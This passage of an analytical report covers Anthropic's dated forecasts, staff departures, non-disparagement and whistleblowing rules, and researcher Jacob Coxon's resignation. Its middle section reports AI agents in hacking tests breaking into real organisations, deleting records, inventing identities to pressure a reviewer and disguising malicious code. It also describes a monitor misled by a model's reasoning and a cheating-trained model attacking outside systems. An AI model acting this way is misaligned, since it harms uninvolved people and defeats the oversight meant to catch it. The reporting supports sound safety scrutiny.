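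Amodei denies that he caused the hostility. In the second part of his August post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" going back decades. He thought a cheerful advertising campaign would only confirm people's suspicion that companies and governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over", but that "actually curing cancer" would work. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

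Distrust of technology companies certainly predates Anthropic, but Amodei offered no evidence of how much his warnings had added to it. A crisis of trust also doesn't explain why a student would give up on a career in software. A prediction that half of entry-level office jobs may vanish could easily have that effect, even on a student who trusts him completely.

He gave a better answer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he wrote that he warned about jobs to give governments and employers time to prepare, not to be a "prophet of doom". He argued that people are worried because the risks are real, and that their concern is democratic accountability "working as it should". He also accepted that fear can turn into "formless anger and violence" if nobody directs it towards solutions. With the essay, Anthropic published a policy framework on job losses and promised to back it with substantial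 money.

Huang's view is closer to Amodei's than it sounds. Asked in March 2026 how Anthropic could have handled its dispute with the Pentagon better, he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). Amodei had said much the same about doomerism two months earlier. They differ over whether jobs and the wider world are in as much danger as Amodei thinks. Which of them is right determines whether a student who gives up on software has lost a good career or had a useful warning.

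## How have Anthropic's warnings compared with events?

Some of the forecasts that Amodei and his critics argue about have now reached their target dates. The table gives scores for six dated forecasts by Amodei or Anthropic.

| Forecast | Made | Window | Score in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, and probably about a year too early for Anthropic |
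| AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Did not happen, though it was true of some engineers |
| A model "may" let an unskilled person do work that takes a virology PhD | March 2025 | End of 2025 | Not shown, and a laboratory trial points the other way |
| AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs | 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | Open |
| "Powerful AI" emerges | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, with months left |
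| A swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Open |

Amodei hedged most of these with "may" or "could", which makes them hard to prove wrong. Only the first has both a firm claim and a deadline that has passed.

### Code and jobs

On 10 March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't say whose code he meant, but Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's.

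On that reading he was badly wrong. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough source, but the gap between the forecast and these estimates is too wide for that to matter much.

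In October 2025, Amodei defended a narrower version of the forecast, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Ryan Greenblatt doubted even this claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* In the same month, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, told NPR that Claude wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

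In later, firmer figures, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the production code the company merged in May 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*. Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 was over 90%, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The two figures may not count code in the same way, but taken at face value, they suggest that Anthropic reached the 90% mark about a year after the deadline. The companion forecast, that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, came true for some individuals. Cherny said in January that he had written no code himself for more than two months, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026).

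In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", and called it a very weak criterion. People had thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer engineers, and he said the two claims were "worlds apart". He is right about that, and in March 2025 he had already said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. But he didn't define the forecast's scope when he made it, and he narrowed it after the deadline had passed.

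The same distinction matters for Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, which extends to 2030. The hiring figures that support Huang's side of the argument show rising demand for software engineers, even though AI is furthest along in coding and job losses might be expected there first. That counts against a very fast version of the forecast, though a rise in total demand could hide a fall in junior hiring. Amodei told Patel that he still expects demand for software engineers to drop by 90% eventually, but he gave no date.

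### Biological weapons

At the same Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei described a model that could let an unskilled person do things that then required "a PhD in virology". He thought such models could raise the number of people able to cause this kind of harm from tens of thousands to tens of millions, unless developers added protections. He said, "We may actually hit that this year."

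Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections two months later as a precaution, so they don't show that the forecast was right. The best direct test is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

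The result is awkward for Anthropic, whose own measurements from about the same time had suggested a large effect. Both findings could be correct, because someone can write a much better plan with a model's help and still fail in the lab, where a lot depends on practical skill. A trial of 153 people can also miss a modest effect. But a forecaster who expected novices to be working like virologists by the end of 2025 should have expected an effect too large to miss.

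The trial is much weaker evidence about current models. The models tested were several generations old by the end of 2026, and Anthropic now treats newer ones as having reached the lower of its two biology thresholds.

### Powerful AI

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", at Nobel Prize level in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Greenblatt, who wrote that post in November 2025, expected the forecast to be clearly false by mid-2027. He also found it hard to tell what probability Anthropic had in mind, because "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while "could", which the company and Amodei used elsewhere, might mean only 25%.

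Amodei's own forecast was later than his company's. In the same month, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that powerful AI was two, three or maybe four years away, and put his confidence at 70–80%. Four years would run to March 2029, so his forecast could still prove right if powerful AI has not arrived by early 2027 and the company's has failed. By early 2026 he was 90% sure of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and expected AI to handle whole software projects from start to finish within one or two years.

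Jensen Huang thinks a similar milestone has already passed. He wrote that "AGI has arrived" when OpenAI introduced its Astra model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has many definitions. Amodei seems to disagree with Huang, since he said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human help, which a country of geniuses could presumably do.

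Even so, events have moved at least as fast as the sceptic predicted. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. METR's central estimate for October 2026 was that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast overall. That is probably a bigger change, because research depends on computing power as well as engineering.

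Outside forecasters disagree widely. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Part of the gap with Anthropic's forecast comes from the definition, since "every occupation" is a much stricter test than "most disciplines". The panel also answered before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer. In November the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic's forecast is early compared with these two, but no longer an outlier.

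### Cyberattacks and the botnet

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei warned about cyberattacks but gave no deadline, so only the direction of his warning can be checked, and that direction was right. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses to test hacking ability. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

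When Amodei gave his botnet warning in September 2026, he thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. No such takeover had happened by early December, but the earliest point in that range is March 2027.

Amodei's warning will be hard to judge even then. A takeover would confirm it, but he could still be right without one, because he was describing what a swarm could do, not what it would do. Developers might also have fixed the misalignment by then, as he was asking them to. The fairest test would be for embedded evaluators to measure in 2027 whether a group of agents could take over in a sealed simulation.

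### Incidents in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic has also warned that developers may fail to find a model's dangerous behaviour in time, and in 2026 it reported some evidence of this from its own models. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it announced that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

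In all four, Claude was doing an exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. The filters that normally block hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

| Model | What it did | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public library | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model got into a security company's database |
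| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped when it realised they were real | Unauthorised access |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |

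Of the three organisations in the July announcement, Anthropic managed to reach two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic judged the incidents more harshly as it learned more. In July it said they were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have believed the targets were simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two alignment problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, set out the two problems. One was biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

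In the experiments behind this change, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

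Anthropic could not find a single root cause. One possible cause is training that rewards cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat at, and that model would attack simulated outside systems to get a better score. The company's ordinary models didn't go nearly as far in the same simulations.

These incidents are fairly strong evidence for the warning that developers will miss things. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as fake. The incidents are much weaker evidence for fears of AI systems with goals of their own. In these four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything.

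### The British test

AISI's case was worse on two of those three points. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had run one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

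In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on people being alert.

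Anthropic's more reassuring findings of 9 September, about concealment and coordination, therefore covered only its own four incidents. It said then that it had not yet assessed the British one. When it did so on 23 October, it called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported.

How alarming the episode is depends partly on the set-up. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' hacking filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the exercise as having no legitimate solution. Willison, a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of thing "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going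 Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

The set-up explains how the attacks were possible, but it explains less well why the model chose them, since some runs went wrong even though the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models.

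*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects improved training or a greater awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they were more aware of being tested, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic released the next model, Mythos 5.1, in September without submitting it to AISI, which gave the institute less chance to settle the question. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first such release.

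AISI has also published more comforting results. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This setting is closer to Anthropic's everyday use of Claude than a hacking exercise is, but the study came out before Mythos 5.

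### From forecasts to extinction

Amodei's record suggests that he is good at predicting which abilities AI will gain but tends to expect them too soon, especially outside his own company. Six forecasts are too few to show whether things he calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and half of these are still unresolved. Nearly all of them also depend on how fast AI improves, so several would fail together if progress stalled in 2027.

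None of this says much about extinction. Being right about code is evidence that someone understands the pace of the technology, but the chance of extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would turn on people and whether anyone could stop them. Nobody has watched that happen or fail to happen. The incidents bear on it more directly, and their effect on a person's estimate can be written as

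odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of such incidents if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of them if it isn't).

Suppose, for illustration, that incidents like those of 2026 are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) should move to 40% (odds of 2 to 3), while someone who had put it at 1% should move to about 2%. The gap between them would grow from 24 percentage points to about 38, even though they had seen the same events. They would probably also disagree about the factor of two. Someone who sees the incidents as ordinary early problems that developers find and fix would put it close to one.

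The lack of a catastrophe so far shouldn't change either of their views much, because both would have expected the models of 2026 to be too weak to cause one. Even several more decades without one would not prove Amodei wrong, since he gave a 75% chance that things would go well.

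## Who left before September 2026, and what may former staff say?

Most of the evidence about what goes wrong inside Anthropic comes from the company itself, and former employees are one of the few other sources. They have seen unreleased models and internal disputes, and they no longer answer to the company's managers. How much the public can learn from them depends on why they left and what their contracts allow them to say.

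### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. He had led the Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. The team researches ways to reduce risks from AI, including misuse of Claude. Sharma posted his resignation letter on X, where it spread much further than he expected, and then reprinted it in his *Why I Left Anthropic*.

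He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company. He had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. He had also developed and deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. His final project was about how AI assistants could "make us less human". A study he co-authored on a similar subject came out the week before news of his departure. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, according to Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*. The researchers found Claude endorsing some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and writing personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

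Much of the letter is praise. Sharma admired his colleagues' sincerity, brilliance and kindness, and their "willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He also warned that the world is "in peril", not only from AI but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and that people's wisdom would have to grow as fast as their power to affect the world. He planned to write, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and spend some time in silence.

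In the short part about Anthropic, Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't name a decision, product or person he objected to, or say whether the company had given in to the pressures. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI that same week, made a far more specific objection, to its advertising plans.

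In a footnote, Sharma mentioned two internal papers in which he had written about these pressures in more detail. One was about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds", and the other was about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them but said confidentiality agreements prevented him.

#### How the press and the company responded

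Many news outlets overstated Sharma's role, including NDTV in *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for his work on AI safety research, and that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was fair, but the statement, as CNN reported it, did not address the pressures he had described.

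Some reports also made his words more pointed. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported him as saying that the safety team faced constant pressures, but he had written about the whole organisation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interpreted him as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. That is a possible reading, but he described only pressure to abandon principles, not Anthropic abandoning them.

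Fifteen days after Sharma left, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of what its rivals did. The timing alone is weak evidence that the two events are connected. Given his job, Sharma must have known something of the company's plans, but his letter doesn't mention the scaling policy.

### Other departures, and some arrivals

Hawley named three more people who left in early 2026. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, became head of preparedness at OpenAI. He wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to deal with them. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who both worked in research, said they were leaving to "start something new". None of the three appears to have left in protest. Scandinaro moved to a competitor, but he went there to work on the same dangers. Under Anthropic's own theory of a race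 to the top, the world gains if he does that job well.

Joe Benton made the clearest protest before September, but criticized the whole industry for underspending on safety, with Anthropic as one example.

People have also left OpenAI for Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month to continue the work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined that August to concentrate on alignment but left after about six months.

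Leike's choice is stronger evidence than most, because he had worked inside OpenAI, left over safety and chose Anthropic. But he joined in 2024, when Anthropic's scaling policy still contained the original promise to pause.

A handful of departures isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic is gaining or losing safety researchers overall. Any company that has hired thousands of people loses some every month, and reporters notice the ones who publish a letter. Departures among founders can be fully counted, because the whole group is known. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still there when it went public. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two co-founders quit within 24 hours in the week of Sharma's letter, leaving half of the original group, according to CNN. But Anthropic's founders control the company, so their staying is weak evidence of how it treats employees who disagree with them.

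### Agreements not to criticise

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that bars a former employee from criticising the company, often even when the criticism is true. Companies usually put it in a severance agreement, which offers a departing employee extra money in exchange for conditions such as giving up the right to sue. Another clause often keeps the agreement secret.

Keeping a gag agreement secret makes it considerably worse, because outsiders who don't know that someone has signed one may take that person's silence for contentment instead of discounting it.

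California already prohibits separation agreements from stopping people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment. But a gag clause can still stop someone from saying that a company is building AI recklessly if they don't believe it has broken any law.

#### OpenAI's version

These agreements became a scandal in the AI industry in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described the one OpenAI used. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2024), it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI has since removed the policy, according to The Information.

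#### The 2024 exchange about Anthropic

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had done something similar. He said he knew from private information that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to speak badly of the company and never to reveal the promise. He didn't think Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested shares, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

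Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company in July, writing that Anthropic had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity". But it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

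He also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, which annoyed several readers. One former employee replied that the agreement was not unclear, because it explicitly forbade any mention of its existence or terms. *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* records that Habryka asked McCandlish to confirm that Anthropic had used confidential agreements. McCandlish grudgingly admitted it, writing that the company was "not claiming" it had never offered one, and that everyone could now talk about them.

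Anthropic's defenders in the thread pointed out that both clauses are standard. One person with a start-up found a gag clause and a secrecy clause in severance templates from both a leading law firm and a leading investor. The defenders also noted that companies tend to offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so many former employees would never have seen such an agreement. At least one former employee, who left in 2023, said he had not seen one.

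Anthropic's terms differed from OpenAI's mostly in the money at stake. Someone who refused OpenAI's terms could lose compensation they had already earned, while someone who refused Anthropic's gave up a payment they had not yet received. In agreements of this kind, that payment is often a few weeks' or months' salary, which most people with something important to say could afford to turn down.

By its own account, Anthropic started revising its contracts two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, but it said nothing in public until Habryka raised the matter. In the meantime, former staff who had signed a secret agreement did not know that the company no longer meant to hold them to it.

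#### The rule now

Anthropic later wrote the promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the current version, it promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop or deter job candidates, current staff or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers can't cover safety concerns, and the person offered the agreement may disclose that the clause exists.

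So a former employee can say that Anthropic is being reckless. Whether they can complain as freely about its treatment of customers or its politics depends on what they signed, and some complaints would be hard to classify. For example, saying that the chief executive misled the staff would probably count as a safety concern if he misled them about a model's dangers, but a cautious person might want a lawyer's opinion first.

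The promise doesn't lift confidentiality, which is the bigger restriction. Nearly every technology company makes its staff keep its secrets, and an AI company has better reasons than most, since a leaked training method could help a careless competitor. But confidentiality means former staff can state a conclusion and often can't publish the evidence for it. Sharma's footnote is an example. He could write that Anthropic faced constant pressure to set its values aside, but not release the papers that might have shown whether he was right.

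### Raising a concern inside the company

Anthropic had a way to report breaches of its scaling policy by 2024 but did not publish its rules on such breaches until December 2025. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy, while OpenAI had one.

Under the current scaling policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient has to be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, protect the person who reported from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.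 If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and "may" also tell the public.

This improves on the 2024 arrangement. An employee explained at the time that reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then McCandlish, or else to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei. Readers on LessWrong quickly noticed that a complaint about Dario Amodei would have gone to his sister. The scaling policy has a special rule for complaints about the officer but none for complaints about the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei now chairs the board. In March 2026, though, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

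A more basic limit is that the December 2025 policy covered only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said it handled other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published.

This limit has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned several of its own duties into recommendations for the whole industry. An employee can't report the company for breaching a recommendation. For example, a researcher might believe that a model past the automated-research threshold has inadequate security against foreign spies. That could have been a breach under the 2025 policy, but it may now be only a disagreement with management, which the channel was not designed to handle.

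*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many current and former insiders interviewed at frontier AI companies did not know, understand or trust their internal reporting systems. One expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal. The interviewees came from across the industry, so their fears may not be typical of Anthropic. The employee who explained Anthropic's system in 2024 said he would post a concern in the company's internal chat, and was very confident that colleagues would welcome it. But he was willing to defend his employer in public, so he was unlikely to need an anonymous form.

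### Going outside

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some employees. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for making certain disclosures, or use a contract to prevent them, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than the "existential threats" in Anthropic's own definition.

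The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

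California law already protected workers who reported suspected crimes to the government. SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting a grave danger that may not break any law, which is what many worried AI researchers think they are facing. It also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so the attorney general can act on some broken promises.

But the act has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Sharma would very likely have qualified, but an engineer on a pretraining team who found the same problem might not. The act also protects reports to officials and managers but not to journalists or the public, so it doesn't cover an employee who posts a warning on X. Former staff probably have less protection too, since most of the act's protections limit what an employer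 can do to someone who still works there.

Reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission has become more useful since Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anyone who believes the company misled investors, for instance about its safeguards, can report it there, and the commission's rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent this. Whistleblowers had already complained to the commission about OpenAI's gag agreements, The Information reported. But the commission can do little about dangers that a company has disclosed honestly, and Anthropic's prospectus disclosed many.

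Anthropic's staff can also talk to METR's embedded evaluators. This may prove the easiest way to reach an outsider, because staff don't have to accuse anyone or breach confidence. Anthropic's right to redact still limits how much METR can publish of what staff tell it.

### How unvested shares keep people quiet

None of these rules deals with money, the most ordinary reason for an employee to stay quiet. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's employees, lists options, restricted stock units (promises of future shares) and shares among the forms their equity may take. Employees come to own equity gradually, as it vests, and those who leave generally forfeit whatever has not yet vested.

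A common schedule in the technology industry runs for four years. Nothing vests in the first year, a quarter vests at the end of it, and the rest follows in equal monthly portions. After the first year an employee who leaves therefore keeps

value kept = value of the grant × (months worked ÷ 48).

The table applies this schedule to an invented grant worth $2 million.

| Leaves after | Keeps | Gives up |
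| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 months | Nothing | $2 million |
| 12 months | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 24 months | $1 million | $1 million |
| 48 months | $2 million | Nothing |

An employee who stays from the tenth month to the twelfth gains $500,000, or $250,000 a month. After that, each month is worth about $42,000, so the financial incentive to stay is strongest just before the first shares vest. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

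Unvested shares give current employees a reason to stay quiet, whereas a gag clause punishes people for speaking after they have left. American employers can dismiss most workers for almost any reason, and an employee who loses the job usually loses the unvested shares too, so the shares can have this effect without anyone at Anthropic making a threat. An employee who is unsure whether a worry is serious enough to make public can do the calculation in the table and may decide to wait. A rising share price makes waiting more attractive because it raises the value of the unvested shares. Companies also tend to grant new shares before the old ones finish vesting, so there may never be a month when an employee can leave without losing any.

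Vested shares create a milder problem, because a former employee who still holds them loses money if a public warning drives down the price. That risk also helps critics, since a warning is more believable when the person giving it could lose money by doing so.

The November listing changed the finances of leaving again. While Anthropic was private, even people with vested shares had few chances to sell them. Now they can sell on the open market, subject to trading windows and to lock-ups, the periods after a listing when insiders may not sell. On the day trading began, Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. People with that much money can afford either to resign on principle or to retire, and unless they give a reason, it will be hard to tell which they have done.

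## How did Anthropic respond when Jacob Coxon resigned and colleagues agreed with him?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, ten weeks before its shares began trading, and explained why in seven posts on X. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other people had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two senior researchers still at Anthropic replied publicly that he was right about the danger. Within a week, Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed.

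### The seven posts

Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, began by writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his second post, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything", overturn any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that everyone had seen progress in each of these areas and that it wasn't slowing.

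In his third post, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he said, executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. He did not give his own estimate of how likely this outcome is.

In his fourth post, Coxon compared his two employers. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In the fifth, he objected to who was making the decision, writing that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack" (its office chat).

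Coxon made his requests in the last two posts. He didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might take measures with serious drawbacks, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". According to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, he was more hopeful about agreements between American companies to pace their work. He asked researchers at the companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and urged them to call for different conditions instead of carrying on with their work without objecting.

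Coxon's argument is close to Anthropic's own argument for existing, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Every company can say that others will build powerful AI anyway, so Coxon thinks someone other than the companies has to make the decision.

Amodei defends Anthropic mainly by pointing to its influence on rivals, but Coxon described colleagues who want to build such AI first because they trust nobody else to. If he was right about them, the reasoning inside Anthropic is cruder than Amodei's published argument and more vulnerable to Bengio's objection that no company is ready to build such AI safely.

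Coxon complained that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, not that it was fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He mostly disclosed how frightened his colleagues were. He did not report a hidden accident, a broken rule or a suppressed finding, though some news outlets called him a whistleblower.

### What he said in interviews

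In an interview the day after he resigned, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

This is hard to reconcile with the first post. Readers told that a company is not acting responsibly would expect an example, and he had none from Anthropic. The two statements are consistent only if he thinks being in the race at all is irresponsible, however careful the company is.

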